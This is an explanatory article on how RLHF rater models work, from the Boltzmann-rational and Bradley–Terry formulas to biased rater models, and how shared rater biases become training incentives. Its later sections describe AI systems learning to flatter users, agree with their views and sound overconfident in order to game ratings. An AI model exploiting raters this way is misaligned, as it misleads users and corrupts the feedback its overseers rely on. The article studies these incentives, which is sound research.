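# Boltzmann-rational and biased models of human raters, and the incentives each predicts

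## From human ratings to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. It is a standard stage in making chatbots, which are built on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next word across very large collections of text. Developers show samples of a system's output to people called raters, collect their comparisons, scores or clicks, and adjust the system to produce more of what the raters rated highly.

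A developer who learns from human ratings has to assume something about how raters make mistakes. The usual assumption is that the mistakes are random, but psychologists and survey researchers have found many that lean in a predictable direction. A system trained on ratings may get higher ratings by exploiting predictable mistakes, in a way that it cannot with random ones.

### One training run

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, divides the process into three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a language model already trained on text and train it further on example answers that people wrote. Good examples are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is often no single correct answer. In the second stage, people therefore only compare answers. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of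 a course on the method that this works because people can reliably pick the better of two answers even when they are far from able to write it themselves.

Liu and colleagues describe one comparison from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback on many language models. A rater asks who the South African president is. One model's reply is "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's reply gives Cyril Ramaphosa as of the model's last update, and adds that political positions change and that it is good to check a recent source. The rater prefers the second reply. The training record contains the question, the two replies and the choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have known who held the office, or may have liked the fuller reply or its cautious tone.

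Some rating screens allow a tie, and others offer only a thumbs up or down. One that Anthropic used for its early models had an eight-point scale with no neutral middle. But according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs of answers, with the ratings reduced to which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

Developers use these pairs to fit a reward model, a function that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. They usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single score, then adjust it until the answers raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Adding ten to every score would not change any prediction about which answer a rater will choose, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

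The third stage trains the policy, which is the rule by which the system chooses its outputs. The system answers a stream of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, a policy that chases its scores without restraint can end up exploiting its flaws. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model of the first stage. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

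average of r̂(x, y) − (1/k) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r̂(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to question x, π₀ is the policy at the end of the first stage, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies' probabilities lie. The number k is the optimisation strength. A large k makes the penalty light and lets training push hard towards high scores. (Liu and colleagues write τ for the weight 1/k.)

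The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as an ongoing process in which teams keep updating the preference data and reward models, so raters judge outputs from systems that earlier ratings shaped. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. They still rely on an assumption about how reward leads to choice, because they are derived from one.

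### Why the fitting step needs a rater model

Developers want to know the true reward, which is the value of an output by the rater's own standard, free of error. Researchers disagree about whether such a value always exists. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites psychological research suggesting that people often construct a preference while they answer the question about it. Even where a true reward exists, developers can observe only the rater's choices. To infer rewards from those choices, they need a rater model, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each rating given what the person values. They can then calculate how probable each candidate reward function makes the recorded choices, and keep the one that makes them most probable.

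The same votes can lead to different conclusions depending on how raters are assumed to choose. Suppose 100 raters read answer A and then answer B, and 70 of them choose B. If raters make only random mistakes, B is the better answer, and the 70–30 split determines how much better. But if people faced with two equally good answers choose the one they read last 70% of the time, the same votes imply that A and B are equally good. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. Swapping the order for half the raters would show which is right, but a developer would do so only after coming to suspect that the order mattered.

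The standard model is the Boltzmann-rational rater, in which a single parameter, β, sets how reliably people pick the better option. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β constant across raters and comparisons. Developers who do this treat every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise.

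### Noise and bias

In *Noise*, Next Big Idea Club's summary of their book, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use two teams of shooters to illustrate two kinds of error. One team's shots cluster below and to the left of the bullseye. They show bias, an error that the shots share. The other team's shots show noise, because they land all over the target, with their centre close to the bullseye. Averaging the scattered shots gives a good estimate of where the bullseye is, while averaging the clustered shots gives a precise estimate of a point below and to the left of it.

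If thousands of raters each misjudge an answer by a random amount that leans neither way, the average error shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate. If each of them adds half a point for a confident tone, the average is half a point too high however many raters the developer hires. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) state that errors in comparisons fade as the data grow if they are independent across raters and over time and centred on a stable target, while a persistent bias in one direction can survive aggregation and enter the reward model. Such a bias survives even when raters err independently, so long as they tend to err the same way. Where raters also share conditions, such as a stressful work shift, their errors may move together, and checking whether they agree with each other will not expose the problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk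 suspect that prolonged strain changes what raters reward. They propose a way to test this but have not measured the effect, and the statistical point does not depend on it.

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that pushes ratings in a predictable direction. Five of them matter most for what follows:

- Framing is a change in judgement that comes from how someone describes an option and not from what it is, as when shoppers rate minced beef higher if the label reads "75% lean" than if it reads "25% fat".
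- Anchoring is the pull of a number or opinion that a person met beforehand, as when a guest who has just read a stranger's five-star review gives a middling hotel four stars instead of three.
- Order effects are changes that come from the sequence in which people meet items or questions, as when a judge at a baking contest scores a plain cake higher because it followed a burnt one.
- Fatigue is the loss of care over a long session, as when a teacher on the eightieth essay of the evening starts to reward length because length is quick to see.
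- Agreement bias is a preference for whatever endorses one's own view, regardless of its merit, as when a voter finds the newspaper column that backs the right party better argued.

This also happens outside AI. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) argues that RLHF is partly a form of survey research and that current practice falls short of that field's standards. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the government should "forbid" or "allow" cigarette advertisements on television. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) recounts this case and the finding that opinion questions are more susceptible to such effects than factual ones. Much of what raters judge in a chatbot's answers is a matter of opinion. The same paper also reports order effects in data labelling, where switching the order of two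 questions changed the shares of material that people marked as hate speech and as offensive language.

Tired raters add noise when they guess and bias when they fall back on a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer. A system can learn to produce answers that satisfy the shortcut.

Of these biases, agreement bias is the one researchers have looked for most directly in preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested 23 features of answers and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although they also tended to prefer truthful answers. Later measurements are more modest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) scored how far answers agreed with the user in three datasets of human comparisons. The share of pairs in which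 the preferred answer agreed more exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and in all three datasets the most common result was a tie.

Some of that lean toward agreement is not an error, since it was often largest where the user was right. For moral or interpersonal claims that do not hold up, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to study diverse values across five countries. So the size of the bias, and even its direction, seems to depend on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

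### Influence incentives

Raters also tend to favour assertive answers over factually accurate ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this to the difficulty of checking facts without outside help. A system trained on such ratings can raise its score by being right more often or by sounding more certain. Sounding more certain is an example of an influence incentive, which is a gain in measured reward that a system can get by affecting the rating without improving the true reward. In the third stage of training, the policy is usually scored by the reward model instead of a live rater, but a reward model fitted to biased choices has the same bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training against such a model can make the bias stronger.

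*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. This doesn't imply that the system desires anything. Researchers worried about such incentives well before chatbots were common. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examined when a system has reason to interfere with the process that produces its reward, and *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls it "feedback tampering" when a system influences the users who train a reward model.

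*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to find possible incentives from the structure of a set-up alone. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are nodes joined by arrows, without loops, where each arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else of interest. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, both posts and opinions affect clicks, and clicks are the reward. For a system trained on ratings, the simplest diagram is a single line: output → rating → reward.

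These diagrams can be used to test for what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. There is such an incentive on a variable when, under every optimal policy, the expected reward would change if that variable responded to a different decision while the rest of the diagram responded to the decision actually taken. They proved that a diagram admits this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. "Admits" means that some set of quantities consistent with the arrows produces the incentive, but not necessarily every set. Since a path runs from output through rating to reward, the system may gain by controlling the rating. But that path exists for any rater whose ratings respond to the output at all, and the arrows are the same whether an answer controls the rating through merit or through an error caused by flattery.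 Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram also doesn't show the relative strength of incentives. That depends on how the rating varies with the output, which a rater model specifies.

Carroll and colleagues note that a system might not pursue an incentive because it has limited data, too little training or low capacity, or because training settles on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best available. Training cannot reinforce flattery that the policy never produces. The incentive also depends on how much power the system has over people, because a system whose outputs hardly affect them has little to gain by trying to influence them. Manipulation can also appear without such an incentive, for example when a language model imitates manipulative text in its training data.

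Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) observe in *Discovering Agents* that a finished policy generally does not adapt when the consequences of its outputs change. The training process does, since retraining under the new conditions would produce a different policy. Saying that a system "gains" from exploiting a rater therefore mostly describes the direction in which training pushes it. They also warn that analysts often assume a causal diagram without much justification, and that a wrong diagram leads to wrong conclusions about safety.

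Even with these qualifications, Carroll and colleagues expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice. Those incentives depend on how raters err, and developers have to make an assumption about this before they can fit a reward model. The incentives they predict therefore depend on the kind of rater they assume.

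## The Boltzmann-rational rater

A Boltzmann-rational rater usually picks the better of two answers, and makes more mistakes when the answers are close in value. The name comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann's formula gives the probability of finding a system in a state of a given energy. For a rater who chooses from a set of options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = exp(β × r(A)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c)) over every option c in the set]

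Here r is the true reward and β is the rationality parameter. With only two options, A and B, this simplifies to

P(A over B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when x is 0.

Suppose answer A has a true reward of 2 and answer B has a true reward of 1. The rater picks A in 55% of comparisons at β = 0.2, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The table also includes a smaller and a larger gap in reward.

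| Gap in true reward | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 55% | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 88% | 99.8% |

A Boltzmann-rational rater picks the better answer at least half the time. At β = 0 the rater is equally likely to pick either answer, and any β above 0 favours the better one.

The probabilities depend only on β multiplied by the gap. A rater with β = 1 comparing answers two points apart has the same choice probabilities as a rater with β = 2 comparing answers one point apart. Developers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*.

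### Where the formula comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives the strength of each with some error and picks whichever seems stronger. He assumed the errors were normally distributed. A year later Ernst Zermelo published the two-option formula above in work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and statisticians now call it the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), who trace this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, write the probability as π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)), where π is an option's strength. Setting π to exp(β × r) gives the version used here.

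Thurstone's account leads to the same formula if the errors have a slightly different shape. Let the rater's impression of A be r(A) + ε(A), where ε(A) is a random error, and likewise for B. The rater picks A when

r(A) + ε(A) > r(B) + ε(B), which is the same as ε(B) − ε(A) < r(A) − r(B)

Suppose both errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale 1/β. The difference between two such draws falls below any number x with probability σ(βx). Substituting the reward gap for x gives the Bradley–Terry formula. At β = 1, each error has a standard deviation of about 1.3. This is large relative to the one-point gap in the example, so the better answer still loses about a quarter of the time.

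Thompson and Singh gave these error shapes a psychological reading in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, the errors are normal and Thurstone's model follows. If it is the strongest of those stimuli, the errors are Gumbel and the Bradley–Terry model follows. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly, so the choice between them makes little practical difference. Both models give every option the same error distribution, which matters for incentives because the errors then favor neither answer. Gumbel errors don't average zero, but their average is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the comparison.

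The same formula can also describe a crowd in which nobody makes a mistake. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommends recipes. Each person values a recipe at a base amount that everyone shares plus a personal amount. If the personal amounts follow the Gumbel distribution, the crowd's choices fit the formula. So a 73% win rate for A could come from a single rater who chooses inconsistently, or from a hundred raters with firm tastes, 73 of whom prefer A.

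AI researchers came to the formula through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's actions. Early methods assumed the person acted optimally. According to Ghosal and colleagues, several groups then arrived at the Boltzmann model at about the same time, for different reasons. One of them, Brian Ziebart's group, relied in 2008 on the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out probability distribution that fits what is known, because it adds the fewest further assumptions.

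Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) apply that principle to human choice in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. The most spread-out distribution with that average is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger ε means a smaller β. The derivation assumes that the observer knows the average size of the person's errors but nothing about their direction, so it leaves out evidence that raters favour confident or flattering answers.

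Jeon and colleagues also turned the formula into a general method for learning from people. The developer specifies the options the person chose from and a "grounding function" that translates each option into something the system might do. In the simplest case, the person chooses between two answers. Someone who demonstrates a task chooses from all the ways of doing it. Someone who switches a robot off chooses between the robot stopping and carrying on, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. When nobody displays the options, the developer has to guess them, and a wrong guess can lead to inferring the wrong reward.

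### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the many-option formula in 1959 from an axiom about choice. The axiom states that an item's chance of being chosen from a short list equals its chance of being chosen from the full list, divided by the combined full-list chances of everything on the short list. Economists call the resulting model the logit model. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made it a standard tool for predicting decisions such as whether people drive or take the train to work.

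Luce's axiom implies independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever other options are available. In the formula, dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves exp(β × (r(A) − r(B))), which contains no term for any other option.

Xu and colleagues show how the formula can go wrong, using the example of a system that guesses someone's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats, "dog" and "cat" should each win half the time. If "feline" is added as a third option with the same reward, the formula gives each word a third. But a second word for "cat" gives dog lovers no reason to abandon "dog", so realistic shares would be a half for "dog" and a quarter each for "cat" and "feline".

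The same flaw can reverse what a reward model learns. Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, using short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. When each query contained one answer of each kind and a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's, the fitted reward model correctly scored GPT-4's answers higher. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three from GPT-4, the reward model could score GPT-3.5's answers higher despite the same majority. For example, if 70% of people prefer the fuller style and divide their votes evenly among three such answers, each gets about 23%. The lone short answer gets 30%, so the formula assigns it a higher reward.

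No rater in that example made a mistake, so the error comes entirely from the rater model. Xu and colleagues find that this flaw does little harm when developers fit a reward model to pairs and then train the policy on that model, as they usually do, but it makes other arrangements risky.

Pairwise data can still contradict the model. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 2 to 1, the formula requires A to beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. A very different observed rate would show that no single set of rewards explains the choices.

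### What the choices reveal

If raters choose this way, a developer could learn almost everything that training needs from enough of their choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate it as Proposition 3.1 of *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The result concerns identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer.

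The proposition covers systems that pass through a sequence of states, each with a reward. A sequence's return, G, is the sum of these rewards, sometimes with later ones counting for less. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the return is that answer's true reward. According to the proposition, the choice probabilities for all pairs of possible sequences determine G up to an additive constant.

The proof is short. Different inputs to σ always give different outputs, so σ can run backwards. If raters prefer sequence s to sequence t with probability P, then

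G(s) − G(t) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

In the earlier example, a win rate of 73.1% at β = 1 gives ln(0.731/0.269), which is 1, the true gap. If we assign any one sequence a return of zero, its gaps from the other sequences determine their returns. Starting from a different value would shift every return, and therefore every policy's average return, by the same amount, which would leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The choice probabilities therefore determine which policy is optimal.

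Because the formula for the difference uses β, a developer who assumes the wrong β gets every difference wrong by the same factor, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The error matters once training penalises drift from the starting policy, because multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as changing the optimisation strength k.

Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of this kind carry more information than perfect ones, because a Boltzmann-rational rater's error rate reveals how much better one option is than another. A rater who never erred would choose an answer worth 2 over an answer worth 1 every time, and would do the same if the first were worth 100. Perfect comparisons therefore give only the order of the options, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a system can either give a safe answer worth 1 or take an even gamble between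 0 and some higher value. The gamble is better on average if the higher value is 5 and worse if it is 1.5, but the three outcomes have the same order in both cases.

Skalse and colleagues caution that the result relies on infinite data and depends very heavily on the exact form of the noise. Many other kinds of random error would not reveal how large the gaps are.

### Why only a better answer helps

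The probability that A beats a given alternative rises with A's true reward, and the formula includes no other property of A. A longer or more confident answer wins more often only if the rater values length or confidence. An answer could also win more often by facing a weaker rival, but this doesn't help a system in training, because the reward model scores each answer separately and the fitting step already accounts for the quality of the rivals.

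With unlimited data, a reward model fitted to such raters equals the true reward plus a constant. Any change to the output then changes the measured reward and the true reward by the same amount, so there is no influence incentive, even when the raters are careless. The output still affects the reward through the rating, as in the previous section's causal diagram, but only by being better or worse.

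This conclusion needs four conditions.

- The rater sees everything relevant to the answer's value. A rater who sees only part of what the system did has to guess the rest, and a system may gain by shaping the guess.
- The rater judges by true reward alone. If a confident tone adds to an answer's apparent value, a confident tone pays.
- The output cannot change β. A worse answer that trails by one point wins 5% of the time at β = 3 and 45% at β = 0.2, so a system with a poor answer would gain by making it hard to judge.
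- The rater keeps a fixed standard. Otherwise a system may do better by changing what raters want than by giving them what they wanted at first.

Researchers who use the model usually accept these conditions without listing them. Lindner and El-Assady (2022) complain in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that most work on learning from human feedback assumes people are noisy but unbiased and do not change during the interaction. Lang and colleagues drop the first condition and keep a rater with a fixed reward function. They acknowledge that Boltzmann rationality is false in practice, but call it an optimistic assumption because they expect real people to cause problems at least as bad as the ones they derive.

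### Errors in the reward model

Even when all four conditions hold, a policy can earn high scores for poor answers. The identifiability result assumes unlimited comparisons, but developers have a limited number. A reward model fitted to limited data scores some answers too high, and a policy trained to maximise the score will tend to produce those answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced the human rater with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true scores. In each pair of answers, it always chose the one it scored higher, so the labels contained neither bias nor noise. They then fitted smaller reward models to up to 90,000 of these comparisons and optimised policies against them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's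 score kept rising. When they generated n answers and kept the one the smaller model scored highest, the true score followed the curve d × (a − c × d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and c are fitted constants. More data raised the true score and narrowed the gap between the two scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller reward models did barely better than chance.

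Selection explains part of the gap. Suppose each fitted score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing the answers with the highest scores then selects for large errors as much as for large rewards, so on average only half of the apparent gain is real. But this effect alone would make the true reward rise more slowly, never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that another factor also contributes, such as errors with a different distribution.

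Poor coverage of the options is another cause. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They prove that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases with four options where always choosing the option with the highest fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best true reward on average. This happens because the fitted rewards of options that raters seldom compared can be far too high. It doesn't contradict the identifiability result, which takes the choice probability of every pair as known. Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy called pessimism, which lowers an option's estimated reward more when there is less data about it. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

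They argue that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a similar effect. Experimental support for this is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted only like stopping training early. It did not raise the true score available at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Random mistakes by the raters change this picture surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulated set-up with up to 300,000 comparisons, once with perfect labels and once with Bradley–Terry noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. Both times, the best achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the noisy results fitted that curve less tightly. This growth is slow,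 since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence from the starting policy should grow only in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. These raters were simulated, and Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

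New ratings can help distinguish this problem from exploitation of the raters themselves. If a policy has found answers that the reward model overrates, Boltzmann-rational raters will tend to mark them down, and adding their ratings to the data will correct the reward model. But if the policy is exploiting a bias in the raters, new raters who share that bias will approve of the answers, and their ratings will reinforce the mistake.

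### Why the model is so widely used

Lindner and El-Assady say the main reason for using simple models of people is convenience, because such models keep learning tractable. To fit a reward model under Bradley–Terry, a developer minimises the average of −ln σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)), where r̂ is the fitted score. This is the standard loss for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it requires no information about the rater. When each option has its own separate score, the problem has a single best solution, provided that the comparisons connect all the options.

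The model also needs little data about people, whereas training a system to imitate recorded human behaviour takes extensive data from the setting in question. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) explains that a Boltzmann model can predict behaviour accurately in new settings without such data, as long as people there act close to optimally. Jeon and colleagues' recipe also covers comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and off-switches with one formula, so developers can combine these kinds of feedback.

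The formula is probably more widely accepted because there are so many independent arguments for it. Hamilton and colleagues collect more than a dozen, including one that shows it uses the fewest arithmetic operations of any formula that meets a few reasonable requirements. These arguments are good reasons to choose the model when nothing more is known about how people err, but none of them rests on evidence that human errors are random.

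Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the difference with a person who can walk to work by any of three routes and takes the same one, which is not the shortest, four days in a row. If the person's goal is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts the shortest route with high confidence on the fifth day, because it treats each departure from the best choice as an independent error. In some of the environments they studied, the model predicted people's behaviour no better than random guessing. When a developer is instead using the model to learn an unknown reward, it can mistake a habit for a preference. If raters choose the more confident answer day after day, the model cannot represent this as a habit, so the fitted reward treats confidence as something they value.

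## How a bias in ratings becomes an incentive

If raters judge by true reward alone, a system can raise its ratings only by giving better answers. But flattery, say, may also affect how good an answer seems. The answer's apparent value is then r + b, where r is the true reward and b, the bias term, is the amount the bias adds. The rater still makes random mistakes, so the probability of choosing A over B becomes

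P(A over B) = σ(β × [(r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B))])

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses a model of this kind. It gives each rater a number for how strongly that person leans towards some attribute, such as length. The bias term equals that number if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it does not. When every rater's number is 0, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

### What a standard reward model learns

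A developer who does not know about b will fit the usual model, which explains every choice by a single score, r̂. Shapira and colleagues prove what happens when the comparisons are unlimited and the reward model can represent any set of scores. The average loss for a pair of answers splits into two parts. One part comes from the randomness of the raters' choices, and no score can reduce it. The other part measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual probabilities, and it is zero only when they are equal. Scores of r + b make them equal for every pair, so they reach the lowest possible loss. As with unbiased raters, these probabilities fix the scores up to a constant. At β = 1 this means that

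r̂ = r + b + a constant

For other values of β, a developer who leaves β out of the formula gets β × (r + b) instead.

This reward model predicts new votes as well as any model could, so the bias cannot be detected from a poor fit. The votes alone are also not enough to work out how much of a score is reward and how much is bias.

A change to an answer that raises b by one point and leaves r the same raises the measured reward by one point. If the change also lowers r by half a point, the measured reward still rises by half a point, so the incentive to make the change, called an influence incentive, remains.

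### A careful answer and a flattering one

Suppose answer A is careful, with a true reward of 2.0 and no bias in its favour. Answer B flatters the user and is partly wrong. Its true reward is 1.2, but the flattery adds 1.5, so its apparent value is 2.7. At β = 1, the rater picks B with probability σ(0.7), or 67%. If flattery had no effect, the probability would be σ(−0.8), or 31%. Raising β to 3 increases the probability of picking B to 89%, because β measures how closely choices follow apparent value.

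The training objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting policy π₀, has an exact solution. Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its score:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(k × r̂(y)) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(k × r̂) over the starting policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the result for a policy that starts by giving A and B equally often.

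| Training | B's share, biased raters | Average true reward | B's share, unbiased raters | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.60 | 50% | 1.60 |
| k = 1 | 67% | 1.47 | 31% | 1.75 |
| k = 5 | 97% | 1.22 | 2% | 1.99 |

With biased raters, the average measured reward rises from 2.35 to 2.47 and then to 2.68, so a developer who watches only that average sees steady improvement. The bias multiplies the odds of B by exp(k × b), which is about 4.5 at k = 1 and 1,800 at k = 5.

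A smaller bias can do harm without making B more common. If flattery added only 0.5, B would seem worth 1.7, still less than A. Training at k = 5 would cut B's share to 18%, but unbiased ratings would have cut it to 2%. A third answer that added flattery to A's content would outscore A, however small the bias.

Ferrara and colleagues produced the same effect in language models by biasing simulated ratings. They ended each answer in a preference dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race but had no bearing on the answer's quality. They simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured certain names, then trained language models on these votes with direct preference optimisation. Two models, with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, signed with the favoured names 47–52% of the time before this training and 96–99% of the time afterwards.

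Results were less uniform with real raters. Ferrara and colleagues also used a dataset of votes by 227 people, whose preference for longer answers was about as strong as their preference for formatting such as headings and bullet points. Training lengthened the smaller model's answers by 96 tokens (words or parts of words) and the larger model's by 68, and some of that length may have been useful. But training barely changed how often the models used formatting, so the strength of a preference in the votes does not by itself predict how much training will change behaviour.

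### Which biases a system can exploit

A bias is exploitable if the system's own output can trigger or strengthen it. A bias toward flattery is an example, because flattery is part of the answer and the reward model can learn to score it.

A confident tone can also bias ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, while the crowdworkers found more. Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68), although Hosking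 and colleagues note that good answers may simply seem more assertive.

Screen position works differently if the rating tool assigns sides at random, because nothing the system writes can then change the side on which its answer appears. Suppose raters add one point to whichever answer is on the left, and A is truly one point better than B. A then wins 88% of the time on the left and 50% on the right, or 69% overall, compared with 73% without the bias. The reward model puts A's lead at 0.8 points instead of 1, but it still favours A. If the tool instead always put the longer answer on the left, the reward model would give credit for length.

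Position effects can also be small. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of how people and language models judge answers in many languages, repeated 10% of its comparisons with the two answers swapped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

A rater who overrates every answer by the same amount creates no incentive, because the extra amount cancels when answers are compared. Biases particular to one rater matter less than shared ones. Ferrara and colleagues split each rater's bias into the group's average and a personal deviation, and prove that a policy cannot reflect the deviations if it has no information about who is rating. Disagreement between raters only partly protects against a shared bias. In the paper's experiment, 20 of the 60 simulated raters had the opposite bias about names that suggested a race, but the models still used the names the majority favoured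 about 99% of the time.

This limit may not apply to agreement bias, because the user's message often reveals what the user believes. Raters with opposite political views may all prefer answers that endorse the view in the question. A reward model can then learn to score agreement itself, even from data that covers both sides of an issue. Information about the user may strengthen the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. But they measured finished models, so this does not show that training on ratings caused the increase.

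### How strongly raters favour agreement

The flattery bonus of 1.5 in the example is much larger than the average effect of agreement in real comparisons. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* examined 15,000 pairs from a dataset that Anthropic collected by asking crowdworkers which of two answers was more helpful. GPT-4 labelled how the answers in each pair differed, for instance in truthfulness or agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted the human choices from those labels. The statistical model got 71.3% of new choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

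No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points when the other features were held equal. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a bias term of about 0.24 at β = 1, which multiplies an answer's odds by about 1.3 when k = 1 and by 3.3 when k = 5. The estimate relies on GPT-4's labels, so if GPT-4 misjudged which answers were truthful, some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for better answers.

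The same paper tested 266 common misconceptions. The researchers wrote plain corrections and had a model generate longer corrections with explanations, as well as persuasive answers that endorsed the mistake. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, scored the persuasive falsehood above the plain correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging messages from other people, so their mistakes were probably due more to the difficulty of spotting the falsehoods than to a wish to have their own views confirmed.

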